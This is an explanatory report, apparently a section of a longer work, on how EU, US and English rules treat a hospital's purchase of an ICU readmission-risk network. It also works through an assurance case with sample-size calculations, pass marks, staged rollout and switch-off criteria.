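Suppose a company sells a recurrent neural network that uses 30 routine measurements from a patient's ICU stay. On the morning round, it shows doctors the chance that the patient will return to intensive care or die within seven days of moving to a ward. The company has tested the network on records from several hospitals, but not on records from the hospital that wants to buy it. As of December 2026, European, American and British rules put most of the duties on the company, and none expressly requires a test on the hospital's own patients.

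### The device class in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), covers software with a medical purpose. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, or in class IIb if such a decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, or in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A literal reading could put any discharge score in class III, because leaving intensive care too early can contribute to a death.

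The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, reads the rule less strictly. Its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) also takes into account how much the software contributes to the decision. For patients in a critical condition, software that only informs a doctor is in class IIa, software that drives the next step is in class IIb, and software that diagnoses or treats is in class III. MDCG revised the guidance in June 2025, but the class still depends almost entirely on what the maker claims the software does, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) explains. The website beudamed, which reproduces device register entries, lists Pacmed Critical, the Dutch boosted-tree product, in class IIa.

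The stated purpose also determines whether the MDR applies. Software that only forecasts how many beds a unit will need next week, the kind of product Pacmed has been moving towards, generally has no medical purpose and so is not a device. A doctor who uses such a forecast to decide on one patient's discharge is relying on software that nobody has assessed for that use.

### High-risk status from August 2028

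A device in class IIa or above needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that checks the maker's quality system and technical documents. This requirement makes an AI device "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, according to joint guidance from the member states' device and AI groups, MDCG (2025). The network would therefore be high-risk in class IIa, IIb or III.

The high-risk rules do not apply to the company yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also lists 2 December 2027, but that date is for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education. The MDR's requirements for clinical evidence, monitoring after sale and incident reporting already apply.

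Systems on the market before August 2028 are exempt until their design changes significantly, and so are the hospitals that use them. If one unit is sold before then, later copies of the same type and model are also exempt. A company that sold its network to a single hospital in July 2028 could therefore go on installing it elsewhere for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason not to change a readmission score, even though retraining can improve it considerably, as it did in Leiden. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

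The timetable could still change. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which of the maker's AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection. A separate proposal to revise the MDR would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The Council of the EU reports that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

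### The hospital's duties as deployer

In the AI Act, a deployer is an organization that uses an AI system under its own authority. Article 26 lists the deployer's duties, and it is not among the articles the Commission may limit. From August 2028, a hospital using the network will have to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It will also have to monitor the network, tell the maker about problems, and suspend use if it has reason to think the network presents a risk to patients.

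Article 14 requires the maker to design the network so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard the output or stop the system. The hospital has to name somebody who may stop it. Neither article requires evidence that oversight catches wrong predictions, and the experiments with misleading diagnostic advice give reason to doubt that it always does.

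A hospital must also make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty could matter a good deal in practice, because if a hospital stores urine output as a negative number, as Leiden apparently does, somebody has to notice and convert it before it reaches the network.

The high-risk rules also require automatic logs, which the hospital must keep for at least six months. Six months is too short for a readmission score, since a single ICU can need nearly two years to detect a moderate rise in events. The hospital should keep each score, with its inputs and the outcome, for several years, as far as privacy law allows.

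Two rules already apply to hospitals. Since February 2025, the AI Act has required deployers to see to their staff's knowledge of AI. The July 2026 amendment softened this duty, so deployers must now take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. For this network, the most useful thing to teach staff would be how low the average readmission risk is, since doctors in the Dutch survey named thresholds far above it. The amendment also allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias, but it expressly does not oblige them to look for bias.

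### A network the hospital trains itself

Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts a European hospital that builds and uses its own network from most of the regulation's requirements, but not from the general ones on safety and performance. To qualify, the hospital must have a suitable quality management system, publish a declaration about the device, and review experience from its clinical use. It may not make the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity.

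The hospital must also justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs, a condition that Citeline's *EU Guidance Details When In-House Devices Are Exempt From MDR and IVDR* also describes. With Pacmed Critical on sale, a Dutch hospital would have to explain why it needs its own model. The best evidence would be a comparison of the two models on the hospital's own patients, like the one in the three-hospital Dutch study. It should test the version that the vendor would install, after any local training.

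Such an in-house network is not high-risk under the AI Act because no notified body checks it, as MDCG confirms. Article 26's duties to keep logs and appoint overseers will therefore not apply to it, even after August 2028. The AI Act's bans on certain practices still apply, and MDCG has promised further guidance because of the risks of in-house AI.

The Article 5(5) exemption suits a large university hospital better than a small one. A hospital can't use it to build a pooled model and give that model to hospitals that are separate legal entities. Those with too few patients to train their own model would have to buy a certified one.

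### Device or decision support in the United States

American law exempts some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet all four conditions in a 2016 statute, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) summarizes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is not itself binding. The FDA issued the revised text on 6 January 2026, and Chen's *FDA Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guide* (2026) reports that a further revision replaced it on 29 January.

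| Condition for exemption | The imagined network |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments | Doubtful if it follows hourly readings from a monitor |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Probably met |
| It supports a clinician's decision or offers recommendations | Arguable, since it gives one percentage and no options |
| The clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation | Doubtful |

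The condition on patterns is a problem for recurrent networks. The FDA's 2022 guidance counted repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern, and recurrent networks are used mainly to follow such measurements over time. According to CITI Program's outline of the 2026 version, patterns still make software more likely to be classed as a device. A score that used only the last charted value of each measurement would have a better claim to the exemption.

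According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the revision relaxed the FDA's position on software that offers only one recommendation. The agency will not enforce device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This doesn't obviously help a readmission score, because a 12% risk is not a recommendation, and both keeping the patient in intensive care and moving them out may be reasonable.

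Lawyers differ in how they describe the FDA's treatment of urgent decisions. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions as factors in whether software merely supports a clinician. In the National Law Review, lawyers still expect device oversight for software that issues time-critical directives. Both may be right, because a doctor with two minutes to act can't review the basis for a recommendation, whatever the FDA considers under the exemption's other conditions. A score on the morning round leaves hours for that review before the transfer. The company would have a much weaker case for exemption if it used the same network to send alarms about patients already on the ward.

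To make the basis of a prediction reviewable, the company would have to describe in plain language the inputs, the source of the data, how it developed and validated the network, and any known limits or missing data (DocNotes, *Clinical decision support*, 2026). A doctor could read all of this and still not know why the network gave one patient 16% and another 8%. SWIFT and the explainable model from Münster would meet this condition more easily. The FDA's guidance does not specifically mention AI (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026), so the network has to meet the same conditions as a points score.

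The network is therefore probably a device. *eCareManager 4.1*, Innolitics' copy of an FDA clearance record, shows that the agency has cleared remote ICU software that includes assessments of readiness for discharge. But that software also collects data from bedside monitors and calculates other warning scores, so its clearance doesn't settle whether a discharge score sold separately is a device. If the company claims the exemption and the FDA does not object, the hospital may buy a network that nobody outside the company has examined.

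### Updates agreed in advance

A company that changes a cleared or certified device may need a new review, which would make yearly retraining slow and costly. American and European law both allow the company to get approval for certain changes in advance. In the United States, it submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how it will make and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission. The FDA's guidance allows plans under which versions differ between hospitals, which suits a network that needs local training.

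In the EU, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the company specified it in advance and the notified body checked it in the original assessment. MDCG describes this rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. It is less clear whether the rule also covers a network that the company trains once for each new hospital and then leaves unchanged.

A plan for a readmission network should state which data the company may use, which performance measures the new version must meet, and when to go back to the old one. One ICU has few readmissions, which makes it hard to compare the two versions. Testing both on the same patients narrows the uncertainty about the difference between them, but one ICU would still probably need more than a year's patients to detect a loss of 0.02. The plan also has to account for outcomes that the score has already influenced. Otherwise, the company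 could follow an approved procedure and still make the network worse.

A hospital that retrains a certified network without the manufacturer's involvement may take on the manufacturer's legal obligations. Under the MDR, these obligations pass to anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance. The AI Act has a similar rule, and the 2026 amendment requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documents, information on known limitations and access for testing. Even recalibration could count as a modification if the instructions don't provide for it. Before buying the network, a hospital should therefore settle who will recalibrate the score and whether the approved design allows separate corrections for groups such as heart surgery patients.

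### Discrimination and disclosure in American hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, as nearly all American hospitals do. A 2024 federal rule applied the ban to tools that support decisions about patient care and gave hospitals until May 2025 to comply. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The duty applies whether or not the FDA regards the tool as a device.

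Almost any readmission network would fall under this rule because it uses age. But a hospital that checked only for such inputs would have missed the racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found, because race was not an input to that score. The general ban still covers such a score, but a hospital can find the bias only by comparing groups of patients.

Another federal rule, HTI-1, requires developers of certified health record software to disclose to hospitals details of the predictive models they supply. These include intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of the training and test data, and the use of demographic data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). More than 96% of American hospitals use certified software, according to the National Law Review. But Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*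 (2024) explains that the duty falls on the developers of that software. An independent company with no certified product could sell its readmission network directly to a hospital without making these disclosures.

In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), ONC, the federal health technology office that wrote the rule, proposes to remove these "model card" requirements entirely. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. In a February 2026 letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label. As of December 2026, HTI-5 still appears to be a proposal, so the disclosure duty remains.

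The agency's reason has some merit, because a description of the training data doesn't tell a hospital how the network will perform on its own patients. But the description can immediately reveal that the developers excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders or counted deaths at home as events. Without a legal right to this information, a hospital would have to ask for it in the contract.

### Two safety cases in England

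Great Britain still regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. The regulations put much software in the lowest class, for which the maker declares compliance without an outside check. Great Britain also accepts devices with a European CE mark, so a company with an EU MDR certificate could use it to sell the network there. In Northern Ireland the EU MDR applies, according to the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*.

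In England, two NHS standards for health software give the hospital a larger role than device law alone would. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, as NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains. DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the organization that deploys the software. The maker must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The hospital must assess the risks of using the software in its own wards and write its own safety case. A hospital that builds its own network must meet both standards.

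The hospital can ask the maker for its safety case report. NHS guidance for deployers calls reading the report essential, partly because the maker may transfer some risk controls to the hospital. For the imagined network, the maker might identify false reassurance from a low score as a hazard. The control could be to have doctors judge a patient fit for the ward before they see the score. The maker can put this in the instructions, but only the hospital can arrange its rounds that way and check that doctors comply.

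NHS England is reviewing both standards and held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The consultation did not suspend the standards, so a hospital buying the network in December 2026 still needs a safety case.

### Local validation

| | European Union | United States | England |
|---|---|---|---|
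| Outside check before sale | Notified body | FDA, if the network is a device | Often none under British device rules |
| Hospital's own safety case | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Monitoring by the hospital | Required from August 2028, with exceptions | No general federal duty | Part of managing clinical risk |
| Search for discrimination by the hospital | Allowed under the AI Act, not required by it | Required | Public hospitals must consider equality |
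| Test on the hospital's own patients | Not expressly required | Not expressly required | Not expressly required |

Approval is based on the maker's evidence for a stated purpose and group of patients. The MDCG expects the data to represent the intended population well enough for the results to generalize to it. A company could meet that standard for Dutch ICU patients as a whole, and hold a valid certificate, even if its network were badly wrong about one hospital's heart surgery patients, as the imported models were in Amsterdam.

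England comes closest to requiring a local test, because a hospital must explain in writing why the network is safe on its own wards, which is hard to do without data from its own patients. But the English standards cover hazard management and set no minimum number of events or limit on calibration error, so whether a hospital validates the network properly depends largely on its clinical safety officer. In the EU, the duty to monitor begins with use, so a hospital could comply and still show doctors wrong risks for months before discovering the error.

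The hospital can close much of this gap in the purchase contract. It can make payment depend on a silent run and require the company to supply scores and inputs in a form that staff can link to outcomes. The contract should require the company to notify the hospital of every update, and give the hospital time to test the new version and the right to refuse it. It should also let the hospital publish the results, because otherwise the next buyer will have only the company's figures.

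## An assurance case worked through for one hospital

The safety case required of English hospitals is a kind of assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Hospitals elsewhere can choose to write one. Suppose the claim is that patients with a displayed risk of 4% have an actual risk of about 4%. The evidence is a comparison of predictions with outcomes, and the argument is the reason that comparison supports the claim. The context is the patients, hospital and software version that the claim covers. Readers need the context to judge the evidence, because a good result in Maasstad was little guide to results for heart surgery patients in Amsterdam.

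### The York method and a sepsis model

The best-known method for building such a case around a trained model comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. The team decides which safety requirements the model has to meet, turns them into measurable targets, documents the data, trains the model, tests it, and tests it again inside the system that will use it. The team writes an argument at the end of each stage and may return to any earlier stage if a test fails.

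AMLAS covers only the model and takes the safety requirements for the whole system as already set and correct. For a readmission score, setting those requirements is harder than assuring the model, because the harm depends on what staff do with the score. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing the acceptable level of risk on the performance of the existing system, published standards, and the views of experts and users. No standard sets a calibration limit for readmission scores, so a hospital has to compare the score with its current practice and ask its own staff what risk is acceptable.

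Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a model that suggests treatment for sepsis. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the model assigns a patient to one of 750 states every four hours and suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Its training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results, here patients' survival to 90 days.

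Clinical experts defined four hazards, each involving far too little or far too much treatment. One was leaving a patient with very low blood pressure almost untreated, and another was giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient who had already accumulated more than 10 litres. The team counted how often doctors had made such decisions in the Boston records and how often the model would have. They then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they chose by trial and error.

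| | Unsafe decisions among 984,269 |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 |

The retrained model made 12% fewer unsafe choices than the doctors. The comparison is a useful example of turning a hazard into a test, but it is weak evidence of safety because the team counted those choices in the model's training data. The label "unsafe" is also doubtful. Doctors left very low blood pressure almost untreated on 54% of occasions, more often in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and some of the patients were probably dying. Festor and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say their project did not cover data management or field testing. A hospital can't leave out the field test, because it shows how the model works with the hospital's own records and staff.

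### What the checklists check

Before testing a product, the hospital can use published checklists to judge the studies behind it. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its evaluation. The questions cover patients, inputs, outcome and analysis, and help the hospital decide whether the reported performance is likely to be biased and whether the study applies to its own patients. They should also reveal whether a model used diagnosis codes written after the event.

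DECIDE-AI, by Vasey and colleagues, is for reports of a system's first use with real clinicians. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it covers clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. The items reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* include the intended users and the system's place in the care pathway. A study can satisfy all three checklists even if its model would fail at a neighboring hospital.

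### Permitted and forbidden uses

The imagined ICU has 1,000 discharges a year, and 7% are followed by readmission or death within seven days. Its staff want to use the recurrent network from the last section. The top claim of the assurance case is that patients are at no greater risk when these staff see the score while deciding on discharge than when they decide without it.

The network may be used only to score adults who are about to move to a ward in the same hospital. The doctor in charge sees the score on the morning round, after recording that the patient is fit to leave and estimating the risk of readmission. If the score is 10% or more, an outreach nurse visits the patient daily for a week, as far as staffing allows. If it is 25% or more, a second doctor also reviews the discharge. Both thresholds come from the earlier cost example, and the lower one produces 175 flags a year.

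Staff may not use a low score to move out a patient whom the doctor considers too ill to leave, or a high score to keep a patient without a review. They may not use the score to set treatment limits, to raise alarms about patients already on the ward, or to compare doctors. Patients in palliative care or with an agreement not to return to intensive care get no score. The software should enforce these rules where it can, for instance by hiding the score until the doctor has entered a judgement.

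### Four hazards, with pass marks

| Hazard | Claim | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false low score leads to a premature discharge | Unflagged patients have the low risk shown, and a doctor judged each of them fit first | Observed-to-expected ratio for unflagged patients in the last two years of records; times in the log | Upper 95% limit below 1.5; judgement entered before the score every time |
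| A false high score blocks a bed | Enough flags are correct, and few cause extra nights | Positive predictive value in the same records; extra nights after doctors start to see the score | Lower 95% limit above 10%; at most 30 extra nights per 1,000 discharges |
| Inputs are missing or wrong | The live score uses the values in the chart, and no score appears without them | Recalculation of 500 live scores; made-up patients with gaps, wrong units and reversed signs | At most one score off by more than one percentage point; every faulty record blocked |
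| The model goes stale | The hospital would notice a harmful change in time to act | Artificial changes inserted into stored records, with the monitoring run on them | A lost input found within a day; doubled odds found within three months on average |

These numbers are choices, and a hospital should write down its reasons for them. With a limit of 1.5 on the ratio, unflagged patients, whose estimated average risk is 4.2%, could have an actual risk of up to 6.3%. That seems tolerable, because a doctor has already judged them fit for discharge and ordinary ward care continues. Two years of records would contain about 350 flags, 70 of them correct. This would put the positive predictive value between 16% and 24%, safely above the 10% at which a visit is worthwhile. The limit of 30 extra nights allows about one flag in six to delay a discharge, and a unit that is always full might choose a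 limit of 10.

A program can recalculate most of the 500 scores, but somebody should check about 50 by hand against the bedside chart. If urine output has the wrong sign in the database, a program that reads the same database will repeat the error and report perfect agreement. If one score in the 500 is wrong, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%.

### How much a silent run can show

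Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend testing a model on at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. This ICU has 70 events a year, so a silent run, with the scores hidden from doctors, would need 17 months and about 1,430 discharges to reach 100.

Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, give a formula for what those events would buy. With O for the number of observed events, E for the number the model predicts and φ for the event rate,

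standard error of ln(O/E) = √((1 − φ) / O)

95% interval = (O/E) × e^(±1.96 × standard error).

With 100 events at a 7% rate, the standard error is √(0.93 / 100) = 0.096. If the observed ratio is 1, the interval runs from e^(−0.189) to e^(0.189), or 0.83 to 1.21. After nearly a year and a half, the hospital would know only that when the network predicts 7% on average, the real rate is between 5.8% and 8.5%.

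In a subgroup with 10 events, the standard error is 0.305 and the interval is 0.55 to 1.82. That is precise enough to detect an error as large as the nearly fourfold one for Amsterdam's heart surgery patients, but an error of 50% would usually go undetected.

Narrowing the overall interval to about 0.9 to 1.1 would take some 5,100 discharges, or five years, while a wider interval of 0.71 to 1.41 would take about 430, or five months. It is harder still to estimate the calibration slope, which shows whether the network's predictions are too extreme. By a rough calculation with the same paper's method, 100 events give the slope only to within 0.23 either way for a score with an AUROC of 0.75. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warn against relying on the 100-event rule for this reason. In their example, a model of deterioration in COVID-19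 patients, the slope alone required 408 events.

A small test also fails good models. Suppose the hospital requires the whole 95% interval to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. The table shows roughly how often a network with correct average risks would pass.

| Data | Events | Interval if the ratio is 1 | Passes at 0.8–1.25 | Passes at 0.75–1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month silent run | 35 | 0.73–1.38 | Never | Never |
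| 17-month silent run | 100 | 0.83–1.21 | 28% | 69% |
| Last two years of records | 140 | 0.85–1.17 | 56% | 88% |
| Last five years of records | 350 | 0.90–1.11 | 98% | Over 99% |

If a hospital set the stricter pass mark and ran the network silently for 17 months, it would reject a perfectly calibrated network almost three times out of four. The hospital would then be tempted to overlook the failure, and if it did, the pass mark would no longer work as a test.

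### Three ways out

The easiest remedy is to use past records. The ICU already has five years of discharges with known outcomes, including about 350 events, and can score them all in weeks. It should recalibrate the network on the first three years and test it on the last two, which are the most relevant, so that it doesn't use the same patients for both. With 140 events and a pass mark of 0.75 to 1.33, a good network passes 88% of the time, and one whose real ratio is at either limit passes about 2.5% of the time.

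Stored records can't show whether the live connection works. In *The silent trial*, a team tested a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants from images, and its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected for these changes, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further silent datasets. A drop that large shows up quickly, so the ICU's silent run can last six months and concentrate on inputs, timing and the 500 recalculated scores, leaving calibration mainly to the past records.

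Pooling data with other hospitals shortens the wait further. Five similar ICUs would collect 100 events in about three and a half months, and a subgroup with 10 events in each ICU would have 50 in total, giving an interval of 0.77 to 1.31. Pooled data are good for finding faults the hospitals share, such as a bug in the vendor's software. They are much less reliable for finding errors caused by local practice, because an overestimate in one hospital can cancel an underestimate in another. Each hospital's ratio therefore has to appear beside the pooled one, even if its interval is wide.

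The last remedy is to widen the range that counts as a pass and to say so openly. Under the 0.75 to 1.33 rule, a displayed risk of 10% could mean an average real risk of anywhere from 7.5% to 13.3%. That is accurate enough to decide who gets a nurse's visit but a poor basis for keeping somebody in intensive care, so a high score here leads only to a second opinion. The hospital should show this uncertainty on the screen and explain it in staff training, as well as record it in the file.

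For subgroups, the hospital could require the whole interval to lie between 0.5 and 2, which rules out a twofold error. A well-calibrated network needs about 25 events to pass this test nine times out of ten. To have that many events in two years of records, a group must make up at least 18% of all discharges. Heart surgery patients might qualify in some hospitals, but patients with liver failure rarely will. For small groups, the hospital can use older records as well or not use the score.

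### A simple regression as the opponent

The network must also beat a logistic regression fitted to the hospital's own patients. The first three years contain about 210 events, enough for around 20 inputs by the old rule of ten events per input, though ten well-chosen inputs would probably do. An analyst fits the regression on those three years and tests both models on the last two. The network passes if its AUROC is at least 0.02 higher and its net benefit is higher at the 10% threshold. Otherwise, the hospital takes the regression through the remaining stages.

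The margin of 0.02 is a compromise between requiring statistical significance, which would reject nearly every network, including some good ones, and requiring only a higher AUROC, which would pass a network no better than the regression half the time. Two years of data can't reliably separate models whose AUROCs differ by a few hundredths, even on the same patients. By a rough calculation, a network no better than the regression would still pass the AUROC test about one time in seven, and one that was 0.04 better would fail it equally often. The regression should be the default unless the network is shown to be better, because the network has more inputs that can break and because the Boston network lost its lead over regression in Chuncheon.

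Developers often don't compare their network with a regression. *Deployment-Aware 30-Day Readmission Prediction in Resource-Limited Hospitals* (Malalha, Burhanuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network in two government hospitals, though it predicted return to hospital, not to intensive care. The only comparison was with a random forest, which ranked patients slightly better (AUROC 0.880 against the network's 0.868) but had a worse calibration slope (1.20 against 0.97). It is therefore unknown whether either model was worth using instead of a regression.

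### From stored records to full use

| Stage | Length | Who sees the score | Who signs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | About two months | The analyst | A statistician from outside the project, and the ICU director |
| Silent run | Six months | The analyst, once each patient's seven days are over | The clinical safety officer and the head of hospital IT |
| Limited use | Six months | The outreach nurses | The ICU director and the senior outreach nurse |
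| Full use | One year at a time | The nurses, and doctors on the morning round | The medical director, who renews or ends the approval each year |

Each person signs for something they can judge, so the statistician doesn't have to vouch for whether the nurses have time for the visits, or the senior nurse for a calibration slope. Nobody from the company signs. The analyst waits seven days before looking at the scores so that an alarming score doesn't prompt them to call the ward and change the outcome being tested.

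Nurses see the flags before doctors do because a wasted visit does less harm than a wrongly delayed or hurried discharge. The period of limited use is also the best time to begin a trial by showing flags for a random half of the flagged patients. Six months would produce only about 88 of the 650 flags such a trial needs, but other hospitals could add theirs.

The approval covers one version of the network with one set of thresholds. Malalha and colleagues recommend logging the threshold, the model version and the date each took effect, along with a monthly summary of calibration. The threshold belongs in the log because their network missed 510 of the 675 readmissions in the test data at the common default of 50%, but 90 at 12%. Changing the threshold changes the system more than most retraining would, so the hospital should repeat the test on past records whenever it does so.

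### When to switch it off

Some events justify switching the score off the same day, without a meeting. They include a score shown for the wrong patient, an essential input missing since the day before, or a patient discharged because of a low score despite a doctor's doubts. Any nurse or doctor can ask for the score to be switched off, and a named person on duty does it.

Monitoring also triggers a pause if the control chart signals excess events or if there are nine or more flags in a week, when the average is 3.4. Chance alone would produce that many flags about once every two and a half years, but if the underlying rate doubled, the pause would come after about four weeks on average. A new laboratory machine or a change of record software also pauses the score unless somebody has tested the change beforehand. Fewer events than predicted do not trigger a pause, but they do require a check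 of whether the ICU is refusing beds to patients who need to return.

To restart the score, the hospital has to find the cause, repeat the test that covers it, and get the same signatures again. If that takes more than three months, the approval lapses. Without such a limit, hospitals tend to restart a paused score because someone wants it back.

While the score is off, the screen should mark it as unavailable and never show yesterday's figure. Doctors still record their own estimates, and the outreach nurses visit every patient once within a day of the transfer, then return to those the doctors rated highest. The unit should practise this for a day every few months so that staff remember how to manage without the score.

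### Paperwork and small hospitals

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a full safety case for a car's pedestrian braking system, sets out the 34 pieces of evidence that AMLAS produces. A hospital that buys a finished network can ask the company for the evidence on data and training, but people can still end up completing a long file just to get approval. The team that wants the system often also designs the tests and writes up the results.

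A hospital can protect against this by setting the pass marks before anyone runs a test and giving an outsider the power to refuse the network. The hospital in this example might well refuse at the first stage, because the network did not beat the regression. Much of the evidence comes from work that a careful hospital would do anyway. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that ran its software without showing radiologists the output, then used the findings to configure the system and prepare its safety case.

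It is harder to show that assurance cases make patients safer. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice. Silent runs lack common rules too. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials, most of which measured accuracy using metrics such as the AUROC. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians found at the time. In February 2026, Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reported that there was still no formal guidance, and that an international project called CANAIRI was writing some. The case for doing all this rests on common sense and on failures that local tests have caught, such as the kidney model's.

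Small hospitals have a stronger complaint because they see so few events. An ICU with 300 discharges a year has 21, so a silent run would need nearly five years to collect 100. Its last five years of records contain about 105, which is enough for one rough overall test but leaves none for recalibration or for fitting a regression. Such hospitals could share an analyst, a statistician and a template for the file, and borrow a larger neighbour's regression to compare with the network. Each would still have to check its own live inputs and count its own outcomes.

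A small unit also has less to gain from a ranking. With 300 discharges a year, about six patients at a time are in their first week on the wards. An outreach nurse who makes six visits a day can see all of them daily, whatever their scores. Even one visit a day is enough to see every patient once. A hospital that can't afford to test the score can spend the money on those visits instead.
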